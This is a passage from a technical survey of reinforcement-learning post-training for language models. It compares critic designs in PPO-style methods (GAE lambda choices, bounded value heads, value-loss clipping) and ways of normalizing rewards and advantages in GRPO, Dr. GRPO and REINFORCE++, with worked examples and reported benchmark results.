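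Gong and colleagues propose a different compromise. GAE reduces the weight by a factor of λ at every token, but most tokens in a line of reasoning are predictable and change little. Their method reduces the weight only at tokens the policy gave a probability below 0.2, which they take as signs of a new step. A 1,000-token response with 50 such tokens then has 50 reductions instead of 999. The method averaged 40.98 on the same benchmarks and also beat λ = 1 with models of 4 and 14 billion parameters. Their theoretical argument is weaker. They prove that fewer reductions give a tighter bound on the bias when the segments have equal lengths, but equal-length segments did not make training more efficient in their preliminary experiments. The placement of the boundaries seems to matter, and the proof doesn't cover that.

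### Changing one setting at a time

In *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (BPCO), Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) looked for other causes of instability using a test with a known correct result. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. A sound recipe should fit such a small set almost perfectly, so if accuracy stays well below 100 per cent, the problem is optimization rather than the model's ability. Each of the 1,500 iterations used 1,024 responses in four mini-batches. They used AIME 2025 as a held-out test, since a model can fit the small set and get worse elsewhere.

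They started from PPO with λ = 1 and changed one component at a time, normally keeping each change when they made the next.

With PPO's clipping, the training reward rose and then collapsed. PPO limits the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities. At ε = 0.2, it stops raising one token's probability once it has gone from 0.001 to 0.0012, but lets another's go from 0.8 to 0.96. Qi and colleagues switched to Divergence PPO (DPPO), which sets one limit on the absolute change in probability. Training was then stable at λ = 1 but became unstable again at λ = 0.99. They kept λ = 0.99, which exposes the policy to the critic's errors, to stress-test the next changes.

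**Bounded predictions.** The expected value of a reward between 0 and 1 must itself lie between 0 and 1, but an ordinary value head can output any number, and theirs went far outside the range. They passed the head's output $z$ through a scaled arctangent:

$$V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arctan z\right).$$

If the critic's predictions are bounded to the reward range, then for rewards of 0 and 1, raw outputs of 0, 1 and 10 become predictions of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.97. With this bound, the training reward approached 1 even at λ = 0.99. A value head initialized to zero starts by predicting the middle of the range instead of zero. The method needs a reward with known limits, which an automatic check provides. The older RLHF setup doesn't provide one, because a reward model's scores have no fixed range and the KL penalties lower the return further.

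Setting λ = 1 for the critic, so that it trained on real outcomes, while keeping λ = 0.99 for the policy, as in decoupled GAE, made training faster and steadier. The change also exposed a flaw in using explained variance to measure the critic. With the old targets, explained variance had quickly approached 1 while the policy was still unstable, because those targets consisted largely of the critic's own earlier predictions. Developers who monitor explained variance should calculate it against the reward each response actually received.

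**Raw advantages.** Many PPO implementations rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard deviation of 1. As the policy approaches a perfect score, the real advantages shrink, and rescaling turns the remaining noise into full-sized updates. Without rescaling, the training reward was about the same and the AIME score was better.

Developers discard the critic after training, so it can use information that the policy must not see. Qi and colleagues gave it the correct answer to each problem. This doesn't change the true value of a partial solution, because the problem already determines the answer, but the critic no longer has to work out the answer before judging the reasoning. Explained variance, training reward and AIME score all rose faster, but the AIME score also peaked earlier and then declined, a sign of overfitting to the 1,460 training problems.

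Without the reference answers, they compared three settings of λ for the policy. A fixed λ of 0.99 fitted the training set fastest, but its AIME score fell after an early peak. λ = 1 avoided the fall but learned more slowly. The length-adaptive formula with α = 0.4 learned faster than λ = 1 and reduced the overfitting. This supports the formula more strongly than the near tie that Gong and colleagues found, though it comes from a deliberately tiny dataset and a much larger α than VAPO's.

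The order of the changes limits what the test can show, because bounded predictions rescued a run at λ = 0.99, but DPPO had already trained stably at λ = 1 without them. Larger experiments give more direct evidence. On about 40,300 problems with responses of up to 24,000 tokens, Qi and colleagues compared BPCO with a baseline that also used decoupled and length-adaptive GAE and differed only in its unbounded critic head and normalized advantages. BPCO's critic explained more of the variance throughout, and its policy scored higher. Removing the bound slowed training and lowered the AIME score, while restoring advantage normalization made only a modest difference. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the baseline's AIME score stopped improving after 100 steps, while BPCO's kept rising.

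Reference answers helped on the larger dataset, where overfitting was less of a risk. On open-ended prompts, where a judge model graded responses against a rubric, giving the critic the rubric improved its predictions but not the policy. Qi and colleagues tested only mathematics and rubric-based rewards. They report the results as curves without tables of scores, so it is hard to say how large the gains are. They also compared the methods at equal numbers of responses, which doesn't account for the memory and computation the critic needs.

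### Large updates as a rival explanation

The first change in the BPCO test was to the policy's update, not the critic. This fits the argument of Li, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Unlocking the Critic* that critic-based training on long reasoning is unstable mostly because policy updates are large and noisy. In their earlier runs, the policy took 2 to 16 gradient steps on each batch of 256 to 1,024 responses, and the randomness of its choices either collapsed or kept growing. After they switched to one step on a full batch of 1,024, a 4-billion-parameter model trained stably for hundreds of steps with λ = 1, and its critic's explained variance rose from −32 to about 0.55.

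With one step per batch, PPO's clipping never takes effect, which could explain why this team had no trouble with ordinary PPO while Qi and colleagues, who took four steps, saw it collapse. But taking one step per batch does not always prevent collapse. In the *EasyPPO* experiments, from September 2026, plain PPO also took one policy step per batch with λ = 1, and its accuracy at answering questions with a search tool first improved, then fell to nearly zero.

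### Truncated responses and noisy prompts

*EasyPPO* traces such collapses to the critic's training data. One problem is responses cut off by the length limit. Their rewards may reflect the limit more than the reasoning, so some GRPO recipes leave them out of the policy update. If a PPO recipe also leaves them out of the critic's training, the objective changes.

Let $C$ be the event that a response finishes. A critic trained only on finished responses predicts $\mathbb{E}[R \mid C]$, the average reward among them. With that prediction as the baseline, and treating the whole response as one action, the average policy gradient is

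$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - \mathbb{E}[R \mid C])\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big|\,C\big] = \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid C].$$

The update therefore raises the average reward of finished responses but does not directly reward finishing. Suppose one policy finishes 90 per cent of its responses and gets 50 per cent of those right, while another finishes 20 per cent and gets 80 per cent of those right. If correct responses get a reward of 1 and incorrect or unfinished ones get 0, the first policy's average reward is 0.45 and the second's is 0.16. The filtered objective counts only finished responses, so it scores the first policy at 0.5 and the second at 0.8.

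The first fix is to filter only the policy's update and train the critic on every response. The baseline is then $\mathbb{E}[R]$, and the gradient gains a second term:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid C] + \big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid C] - \mathbb{E}[R]\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(C).$$

The new term pushes the policy toward finishing its responses whenever finished responses get more reward than the overall average. Its factor is 0.05 for the first policy in the example and 0.64 for the second, so the push gets stronger as truncation gets worse.

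Training curves on programming problems support this. When the team filtered unfinished responses out of both the policy's and the critic's updates, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model earned more reward on the responses it finished, but the share it left unfinished approached 100 per cent. Filtering only the policy's update gave the best overall reward of the three options, though truncation still spiked near step 160. This version eventually collapsed on AIME problems, so the fix isn't sufficient by itself.

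The other problem is that some prompts have much noisier rewards than others. For a linear value head with internal state $h$, the expected squared size of the critic's gradient at a prompt is

$$\lVert h\rVert^2\Big[\big(V - \mathbb{E}[R]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(R)\Big].$$

Better predictions reduce the critic's error about the average reward, but not the variance of the rewards around that average. Suppose the critic already predicts the average reward exactly for two prompts. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5 for one prompt and 0.05 for the other, the noisier prompt's squared gradients are 100 times as large on average, even though the critic has nothing left to learn about either average. In a finite batch, those gradients can outweigh the gradients from prompts on which the critic is still wrong. The imbalance is worst when scores are continuous, as in programming tasks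 that reward faster code.

The second fix divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its rewards. This leaves the best prediction unchanged and evens out the noise. Estimating the standard deviation takes several responses per prompt (16 or 32 in these experiments), so the method loses a critic's advantage of needing only one. The team suggests estimating the noise in advance but leaves that to future work.

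The third fix splits the critic's batch into four mini-batches. When one extreme response triggers gradient clipping, only the update from that quarter of the batch shrinks. Smaller mini-batches average out less noise, so this fix depends on the second one, dividing by the standard deviation. Without that division, splitting the batch turned a temporary drop in performance into a lasting collapse.

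The table gives each method's best validation score on programming problems (FrontierCS), AIME 2024 and question answering with a search tool (Search-R1). HL-Gauss PPO uses a critic that predicts a distribution over possible rewards instead of one number.

| Method | FrontierCS | AIME 2024 | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.90 | 64.06 | 39.48 |
| PPO, filtering only the policy's update | 13.91 | 60.73 | 41.74 |
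| HL-Gauss PPO | 10.43 | 63.13 | 42.33 |
| VAPO, without its imitation loss | 5.58 | 54.90 | 40.36 |
| EasyPPO | 14.82 | 65.52 | 43.22 |

EasyPPO's relative gains over PPO are 14.89, 2.28 and 9.47 per cent, or 1.92, 1.46 and 3.74 points. Each figure comes from one run per method and task. The gain on AIME is less than half a problem on a 30-problem test and could easily be chance. The evidence for stability is stronger. EasyPPO was the only method that didn't collapse on any task. In three runs of each method on FrontierCS, EasyPPO never collapsed, while the filtering-only version collapsed twice. The table uses each run's best checkpoint, so it leaves out most of the damage from later collapses.

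VAPO did much worse than plain PPO with λ = 1 on both FrontierCS and AIME. The two methods shared settings, so the main difference between them was VAPO's length-adaptive λ. These are single runs by a rival team, but together with the result from Gong and colleagues, they make λ = 1 the safer default. The case for length-adaptive λ is stronger when α is large enough for the final reward to reach the early tokens, as in BPCO.

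### Using λ = 0 on some problems

Most of this work moves λ toward 1, but *Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) sets it to 0 on problems where the critic has proved accurate. At λ = 0 the advantage doesn't include the final reward, so the policy can learn from an unfinished response.

AC2 takes a partial response from an earlier attempt and has the policy write 16 continuations of up to 10,000 tokens each. The critic estimates the chance of success at the end of each continuation. If one continuation gets 0.6 and the group averages 0.4, every token in that continuation gets an advantage of 0.2. The average also becomes the critic's target for the point where the continuations began. The critic is the policy model, prompted to give a number from 0 to 1, and its prompt includes an earlier correct solution if one exists.

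A problem qualifies for this treatment after the critic's recent average error over all problems has fallen below 0.20, its last error on that problem has fallen below 0.18, and the policy has solved the problem at least once. On other problems the continuations run to the end and the policy learns from real rewards, which corresponds to λ = 1. The method also finishes the continuations for a quarter of the qualifying problems to check that the critic is still accurate.

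The Stanford team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 5,200 olympiad proof problems, with a limit of 50,000 tokens per response and a judge model to grade the proofs. On a benchmark of 60 problems, AC2 passed GRPO's best score of 18.5 per cent with 40 per cent as much computation for generating text, and it peaked at 20.6 per cent. This comparison excludes the computation used for the critic's evaluations, the judge and the parameter updates. When only the best of 16 attempts at each problem counted, the two methods leveled off at about the same score.

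Restricting the critic to qualifying problems was essential. Wen and colleagues also tried using the critic on every problem once the critic's average error was low enough. That run's score fell from 13.6 to 13.1 per cent between steps 30 and 40, while a comparable run with the restriction reached 15.3 per cent. With continuations of 2,000 tokens, performance peaked early and then fell, although the points at which partial responses could be cut were also different in this run.

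Setting λ to 0 is less extreme in AC2 than in ordinary GAE, where the critic's errors could easily swamp the small differences between neighboring predictions. AC2 evaluates the text once every 10,000 tokens, by which time the continuations may differ substantially. It also compares 16 continuations of the same text, so an error that affects them all equally cancels out. At step 80, the critic's prediction at the starting point was off by 0.21 on average. The average of its predictions at the ends of the continuations was off by 0.11 in the groups for which it had scored all 16. Like the segment method of Gong and colleagues, AC2 suggests that the number of times the critic is used to compute an advantage matters as much as λ.

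The main limitation is that the method has to revisit problems, because it uses earlier finished attempts at a problem to measure the critic's error on it. A developer with enough data to use each problem only once couldn't apply the method in this form.

### Clipping the value loss

Value-loss clipping applies the idea behind PPO's policy clipping to the critic. It lets training reuse a batch without moving the predictions too far from the ones that produced the advantages. The form in OpenAI's code is

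$$L_V = \max\Big[\big(V - \hat G\big)^2,\ \big(V_{\mathrm{clip}} - \hat G\big)^2\Big], \qquad V_{\mathrm{clip}} = V_{\mathrm{old}} + \mathrm{clip}\big(V - V_{\mathrm{old}},\, -\varepsilon,\, \varepsilon\big).$$

Suppose the old prediction is 0, the target is 1 and ε is 0.2. Once the new prediction passes 0.2, the clipped squared error, $0.8^2 = 0.64$, is larger than the unclipped one, so the loss uses it. The clipped error doesn't depend on the critic's parameters at that point, so the gradient is zero and the prediction stops moving for that batch. Going from 0 to 1 therefore takes at least five batches.

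The ε in value clipping is in units of reward, while the policy's limit is a ratio. A limit of 0.2 is a fifth of the range when rewards are 0 or 1. But if a critic is copied from a reward model and its early predictions are 5 points too low, correcting them under the same limit would take 25 batches or more. Value clipping can therefore slow the correction that long responses need.

Few current recipes mention value clipping, which limits how far the critic's predictions can move from their old values. *EasyPPO* uses a limit of 0.2 for every critic that predicts a single number, without testing other limits. In the plain PPO runs, the limit had no effect because the critic took one step per batch and its predictions had not yet moved. EasyPPO's own critic takes four steps, so the limit can have an effect there. BPCO bounds the predictions themselves and defines the critic's loss as a plain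 squared error. AC2's critic learns to output the right number as text, so there is no squared error to clip.

The older ablations, on robots and in RLHF, give no reason to bring back value clipping. A developer whose critic takes one step per batch can ignore the setting. If the critic takes several steps, turning clipping off is the reasonable default, and anyone who keeps it on should choose ε to match the scale of the rewards.

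## Normalizing rewards and advantages

Whether a value-clipping limit of 0.2 is loose or tight depends on the scale of the rewards, and a learned reward model has no natural scale. Its training loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score wouldn't change the loss. The spread of the scores is less arbitrary, because a difference of 1 corresponds to particular odds that a person prefers one response to the other, but it still varies with the training data. Across Hugging Face's four 2.8-billion-parameter summarization reward models, which differed only in their random seeds, the mean score on validation data had a standard deviation of 2.4, compared with a typical spread of 1.4 among the scores within one model.

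RLHF code has dealt with this problem in four places. Papers loosely call all four "normalization", "scaling" or "whitening", although they act on different numbers and have different effects.

### Four operations that share a name

**Rescaling the reward model once.** OpenAI's 2019 code applied a fixed gain $g$ and bias $b$ to every score:

$$R' = gR + b, \qquad g = \frac{1}{\sigma_D}, \qquad b = -\frac{\mu_D}{\sigma_D}.$$

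Here $\mu_D$ and $\sigma_D$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for responses sampled from the pretrained model. If the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2, a score of 5 becomes 1. According to Hugging Face's reproduction, the code did this normalization both before and after training the reward model, then kept the mean and standard deviation fixed during PPO.

The scale matters mainly because of the KL penalty. With total KL divergence $K$, the reward for a response is

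$$gR + b - \beta K = g\left(R - \frac{\beta}{g}K\right) + b,$$

so doubling the gain has the same effect as halving β. Without rescaling, a β tuned for one reward model could be far too weak or too strong for the next. OpenAI's 2020 summarization project set only the zero point, by shifting the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0.

**Normalizing by running statistics.** PPO-max updates the mean and standard deviation from a record of past rewards and then clips the result:

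$$\tilde R = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{R - \mu_{\mathrm{run}}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{run}}},\, -\delta,\, \delta\right).$$

Normalization and clipping are meant to keep rewards in a stable range and stop a few extreme scores from dominating an update. Zheng and colleagues tried clipping limits as tight as δ = 0.3. If scores followed a bell curve, about three quarters would be clipped to one of the two limits, so the reward would mostly show whether a response beat the average. Training at this setting was stable for a while, but the KL divergence and the other warning signs kept rising, which suggested to the team that a longer run would collapse too. Looser limits led to higher rewards late in training, though not necessarily to better answers. The team recommends a loose limit combined with a KL penalty. Dividing scores by a running standard deviation also changes the effective strength of that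 penalty during training, since a larger divisor has the same effect as raising β.

**Whitening per-token rewards.** After adding the KL costs, OpenAI's code rescaled all the token rewards in a minibatch and put their mean back:

$$\tilde r_t = \frac{r_t - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 10^{-8}}} + \mu.$$

In Hugging Face's example, nine rewards evenly spaced from 1.2 to 2.0 are rescaled to range from 0.05 to 3.15, with the mean still at 1.6. PyTorch's default variance formula gives a range of 0.14 to 3.06 because it divides by $n-1$ instead of $n$, but the difference is negligible in a batch of thousands of tokens. The rescaling applies to the reward model's score and the KL penalties together, so it doesn't change the balance between them. It mainly keeps the scale of the critic's targets steady.

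**Whitening advantages.** The last operation comes after GAE and affects only the policy's update:

$$\tilde A_t = \frac{\hat A_t - \mu_A}{\sigma_A + \epsilon}.$$

Whitening advantages means subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, both computed over all the tokens in a minibatch. This keeps the policy's updates at a similar size when the rewards grow or shrink. Adam already cancels most of any constant factor in the gradient, so whitening matters mainly when the advantages' spread changes from batch to batch, or when gradient clipping makes their absolute size important. But Qi and colleagues got better results without whitening as their policy approached a perfect score. Zheng and colleagues found that clipping advantages tightly had much the same effect as clipping rewards, and they prefer to clip rewards.

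### When the critic makes reward whitening redundant

A run that whitens its advantages may gain nothing from whitening its token rewards as well. Whitening replaces each reward $r_t$ with $w r_t + c$, where $w = 1/\sigma$ and $c = \mu(1 - 1/\sigma)$. With no discounting and λ = 1, the return from token $t$ of a $T$-token response becomes

$$\tilde G_t = w G_t + c\,(T - t + 1).$$

If the critic's prediction changes in the same way, to $wV(s_t) + c(T-t+1)$, the second term cancels and the new advantage is $w$ times the old one. This also holds for other values of λ, because GAE is linear in the rewards and the predictions. Advantage whitening then removes $w$. The critic's squared error grows by a factor of $w^2$, which a smaller weight on the value loss can offset. The same argument applies to the one-time gain and bias, as long as β is multiplied by the gain. A critic and a few adjusted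 settings can therefore reproduce both operations.

The argument assumes that $w$ and $c$ are the same in every batch, which is nearly true only when batches are large. It also assumes that the critic has already adapted to the scale of its targets. A new critic may learn more slowly from targets of 50 than from targets of 1, and a value-clipping limit of 0.2 does not adjust to the larger scale.

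The most doubtful assumption is that the critic can predict $c(T-t+1)$, which depends on how many tokens remain. The critic can learn only the average. A response that runs longer than expected therefore gains or loses $c$ for every extra token, so whitening rewards or penalizes length. Suppose a typical response has 40 tokens, a score of 4 and no KL penalty. The mean reward per token is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.62, so $w$ is 1.6 and $c$ is −0.06. Whitening scales the score to 6.4, and every ten extra tokens lower the total reward by 0.6.

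In OpenAI's 2019 style tasks, every sampled response had 24 tokens, so the constant changed each response's total reward by the same amount. Response lengths varied in Hugging Face's summarization runs, and the models trained with whitening wrote shorter summaries. A per-token penalty would explain this if the code excluded padding from the calculation. But the whitening function printed in the catalogue has no mask for padding, and if padding tokens also receive the constant, it again changes every response's total by the same amount.

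### What is left to normalize when the reward is 0 or 1

Scores from an automatic check have a known zero and a known range, so they don't need a gain and bias to correct them. If the recipe also drops the KL penalty, the score no longer has to be balanced against it. Changing the rewards from 0 and 1 to −1 and 1 shifts them and doubles their differences, but a baseline that follows the average reward removes the shift, and Adam cancels the doubling.

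The rewards still vary more on some prompts than on others. Their standard deviation is 0.5 on a prompt that the policy solves half the time and 0.22 on one that it solves 5 per cent of the time. GRPO divides each response's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group, which restores normalization separately for each prompt.

If $k$ of the eight responses are correct, the standard deviation of the rewards is $\sigma = \sqrt{k(8-k)}/8$. The table gives the advantages with and without dividing by $\sigma$. The last two columns give the size of the group's total update, which the next paragraphs explain.

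| Correct responses | σ | Advantages with division (correct, incorrect) | Advantages without division (correct, incorrect) | Update with division | Update without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.33 | +2.65, −0.38 | +0.875, −0.125 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | +1, −1 | +0.5, −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.33 | +0.38, −2.65 | +0.125, −0.875 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0 or 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

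In a group of eight responses, a lone success gets 2.65 times the advantage of a success in an evenly split group, but the seven failures get small advantages. *What Broke & Why* concludes that GRPO puts most weight on prompts where nearly all responses get the same result and very little on prompts where results are split. That is true of the single rare response but not of the group as a whole.

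Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the total. Let $\bar s_+$ be the average gradient of the log-probability over the correct responses and $\bar s_-$ the average over the incorrect ones. Before any clipping, the group's average update for a group of size $G$ is

$$\frac{1}{G}\left[k\,\frac{1-\mu}{\sigma}\,\bar s_+ - (G-k)\,\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\,\bar s_-\right] = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad \mu = \frac{k}{G}.$$

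Without dividing by the standard deviation, the factor in front is $\sigma^2$. Groups split evenly between successes and failures have the largest factor either way. A group with one success has 66 per cent of the even group's factor with the division and 44 per cent without it, so the division narrows the gap between hard and medium prompts but doesn't reverse it.

The division also changes what training maximizes. Let $p$ be the policy's chance of solving a prompt. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows that without the division the expected update is $\frac{G-1}{G}\nabla p$, so training raises the average success rate, and a gain of one percentage point counts the same on every prompt. With the division and very large groups, training raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, whose slope is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This slope is 2 at $p = 0.5$ and 4.6 at both 0.05 and 0.95, so a one-point gain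 on a prompt the policy solves 5% or 95% of the time counts 2.3 times as much as on one it solves half the time.

Real groups are small, which weakens the effect. With eight responses, a prompt with a 5 per cent success rate produces no correct response 66 per cent of the time, and the policy then learns nothing from the group. Bay and Yearick calculate that the average update on such a prompt is 54 per cent of its large-group value, compared with 93 per cent for a prompt with a 50 per cent success rate. The ratio of 2.3 therefore drops to about 1.3. By the same formula, it can't exceed about 1.4 for any prompt with groups of eight, though this limit rises with group size.

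### Dr. GRPO and the objections to the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, called this reweighting a "question-level difficulty bias". They note that older reinforcement learning code usually normalized advantages over a whole batch, which scales every question equally, while GRPO normalizes within each question. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), removes the division by the standard deviation. It also stops dividing each response's loss by its length, because that division means long wrong answers are penalized less per token.

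The paper that introduced Dr. GRPO compares it with GRPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this continued growth, and its incorrect responses on five benchmarks were substantially shorter. A Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining behaved similarly. The two methods had comparable accuracy, and the paper claims better use of tokens rather than better reasoning.

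Dr. GRPO stops dividing by both length and the standard deviation, and the benefit appeared in response length, which the length term affects directly. This is good evidence against dividing by length and almost none against dividing by the standard deviation. The paper's best-known result, a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 43.3 per cent on AIME 2024 after 27 hours of training on eight GPUs, doesn't isolate the effect of the standard deviation either, because the team report no matching run with that division restored.

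Bay and Yearick give some reason to keep dividing by the standard deviation. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, they calculate that the division raises the share of the update that goes to very easy and very hard problems from 13.9 to 24.7 per cent. In a simulation with 6,000 prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled. However, the simulation treated each prompt as a single adjustable probability, so learning one problem couldn't help with another, although it can in a language model.

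GRPO's objective is biased relative to the average success rate, but that is not necessarily a flaw, because a developer may want a model to solve new hard problems more than to solve medium ones more reliably. GRPO's weighting also favors raising the success rate from 94 to 95 per cent on problems the model has nearly mastered, which few developers would choose on purpose. Several other methods have dropped the division by the standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, lists GPG and AAPO, which instead rely on clipping, data filtering or momentum for stability.

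### Batch-wide normalization in REINFORCE++

A developer can keep the size of updates steady without reweighting prompts by dividing every advantage in the batch by the same number. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, propose two critic-free methods that do this. The basic version needs only one response per prompt. It subtracts the KL costs from the reward, as PPO does, and then whitens the result over a batch of perhaps 1,024 responses. The version for reasoning and tool use samples a group for each prompt and first subtracts the group's mean:

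$$A'_i = R_i - \mu_{\mathrm{group}}, \qquad \tilde A_i = \frac{A'_i - \mu_{\mathrm{batch}}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{batch}} + \epsilon}.$$

In a batch with just two of the groups from the table, one with a single success and one with four, the standard deviation of all 16 centered rewards is 0.42. Dividing by it gives advantages of +2.06 and −0.29 in the hard group and +1.18 and −1.18 in the even one. These are the undivided advantages multiplied by 2.36, so within a batch this version of REINFORCE++ weights prompts exactly as Dr. GRPO does.

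When the rewards in a group are nearly equal, GRPO can give tiny differences in reward the same advantages as large ones. If seven responses score 0.500 and one scores 0.501, the last gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer among seven failures. This can easily happen with a learned reward model, but not with rewards of 0 and 1, where two responses either tie or differ by the whole range. Hu and colleagues also argue that nearly equal rewards can make GRPO's advantages "explode", but no advantage in a group of eight can exceed $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$, because an outlier raises the standard deviation as well.

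Their experiments favor batch-wide normalization, though not always by much:

| Task and measure | REINFORCE++ version | REINFORCE++ | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with a learned reward, Arena-Hard score | One response per prompt | 46.7 | 46.8 |
| Logic puzzles, average accuracy | Several responses per prompt | 62.1 | 55.7 |
| Mathematics from a base model, AIME 2024 | Several responses per prompt | 21.0 | 19.0 |
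| Mathematics from a base model, MATH-500 | Several responses per prompt | 72.0 | 73.0 |
| Mathematics with Python tools, average accuracy | Group mean subtracted | 24.1 | 22.6 |

On the chat task, REINFORCE++ matched GRPO with a quarter of the responses per prompt, and its policy stayed closer to the reference model. RLOO, which samples groups but doesn't divide by their standard deviation, scored 44.6 on the same task, 2.2 points below GRPO. This suggests that the division isn't GRPO's main problem. In the tool-use experiment, PPO with a critic scored 21.9. REINFORCE++ beat GRPO by 1.5 points there, but it also used a different KL estimator, so the lead may not come from normalization alone.

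The most dramatic comparison used only 30 training problems, from AIME 2024. GRPO scored 95.0 per cent on them, but on the AIME 2025 problems it scored 0 per cent with one attempt and 0.4 per cent with 16. REINFORCE++ scored 71.0 per cent on the training problems, and on the new ones it scored 2.5 per cent with one attempt and 40.0 per cent with 16. The gap at 16 attempts is large, but GRPO had fitted the training set much more closely by then, and an earlier GRPO checkpoint might have done better on new problems. The comparison shows the risk of training too long on a tiny dataset more than it measures how much the division harms a normal run.

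Hu and colleagues cite three later projects in support. ScaleRL is the most informative because it compared the two kinds of normalization directly, in a study that used 16,000 GPU-hours. According to Hu and colleagues, it found batch-wide normalization slightly better in both efficiency and final performance. A slight advantage fits the arithmetic above, in which the division changes the relative weight of prompts by less than half when groups are small.

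The REINFORCE++ paper also recommends rewards of −1 and 1 for the basic method, and says the version that subtracts the group mean works with either those or 0 and 1. The first recommendation is puzzling because, under the paper's own formula, whitening over the batch gives both schemes the same advantages unless a KL penalty is included. With a KL penalty, moving from 0 and 1 to −1 and 1 halves the penalty's relative weight, so any observed benefit may have come from a weaker penalty.

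### Penalties for responses that never finish

Some rewards come from a rule that overrides the reward model. In OpenAI's 2019 style tasks, each continuation had to contain a period between tokens 16 and 24. The code cut the text at that period and scored the truncated text. A continuation without such a period got a fixed reward of −1. The period crudely approximated the end of a sentence, and the rule was meant to make the samples easier for people to judge.

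OpenAI's 2019 paper calls this step "rejection sampling", but the 2019 code kept every continuation in the PPO batch, including failed ones so that the policy would learn to avoid them. Meta later used a different method with the same name for Llama 2 and Llama 3.

For summaries, Hugging Face applied the same −1 to any response without an end-of-text marker. The severity of that penalty depends on the normalization. In the 2019 setup, scores started with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so an unfinished response ranked below roughly five sixths of finished ones. Hugging Face's summarization code set only the mean. In one of its examples, a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model scored the supervised model's summary at −3.42 and the human-written one at −1.66, so an unfinished summary would have ranked above both. The PPO model's summary scored 2.87, so by the end of training an unfinished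 summary would have scored nearly 4 points lower. A fixed penalty can thus be too weak early in a run, when it matters most. Setting the penalty a chosen number of standard deviations below the average score is safer.

Automatic checks have made this rule mostly unnecessary. A response cut off before its final answer gets 0 because the checker finds no correct answer in it. Developers still add smaller reward terms for format and length. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward included a term for putting the reasoning between the required tags, and DAPO's length penalty grows gradually from 0 to −1 as a response nears the maximum length.

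Dividing by the group's standard deviation can greatly amplify such small terms. Suppose all eight responses to a prompt are correct, but one loses 0.1 for a formatting mistake. The rewards are seven 1s and a 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.033. With the division, the response with the mistake gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38. It would get the same advantage if it were the only wrong answer in the group. Without the division, it gets −0.0875 and the others get +0.0125. The developer chose 0.1 so that format would matter a tenth as much as correctness, but GRPO's division cancels that weighting whenever the responses are otherwise equal. If all eight are wrong, format alone likewise determines the update.

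Length limits may cause similar trouble. Hu and colleagues report that in DLER, a project that shortened responses by cutting them off, accuracy declined with group-wise normalization but stayed stable with batch-wide normalization.

### Choosing by type of reward

The old one-time rescaling is still worthwhile with a learned score. It requires one pass over a fixed set of responses, and it lets the developer keep the same β and any fixed penalties when changing reward models. After that, whitening the advantages over the batch is enough. Whitening token rewards may add a length effect and has no measured benefit. A loose clip is a reasonable precaution if the reward model sometimes produces extreme scores. Dividing by each group's standard deviation is risky because it enlarges differences that are smaller than the reward model's error.

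When the reward comes from a binary check, it needs no normalization. Subtracting the group's mean reward, or using a critic, provides the baseline. Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the objective. A developer who wants the highest average success rate should leave it out, while one who cares more about rarely solved problems has some reason to keep it. With groups of eight the difference is modest, so this choice deserves less attention than the mix of problems in the training set.

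The experiments above didn't test rubric scores or continuous task scores, so the advice for these comes from the formulas. A rubric score, such as 7 points out of 10 from a judge model, has a known range but a noisy judge. If seven responses get 7 and one gets 8, the extra point may be noise, but GRPO would give that response an advantage of +2.65. Dividing by the maximum score and subtracting the group's mean, without dividing by the standard deviation, keeps a one-point difference at a tenth of the range.

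Continuous scores, such as the running time of a program, present the one case where scaling each prompt separately has a clear purpose. Saving a second means little on a task that takes an hour and a great deal on one that takes two seconds. It is better to fix this in the reward itself, for instance by scoring the speed-up over a reference solution and capping it. If no reference exists, dividing by the group's standard deviation is defensible with a lower limit on the divisor:

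$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\max(\sigma,\ \sigma_{\min})}.$$

The developer can estimate $\sigma_{\min}$ by running the same program several times and measuring how much its score varies. Score differences smaller than $\sigma_{\min}$ stay small in the update. *EasyPPO* also divides by each prompt's standard deviation, but only in the critic's loss, so this division doesn't change what the policy is trained to do.

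## Setting, scheduling or dropping the KL penalty

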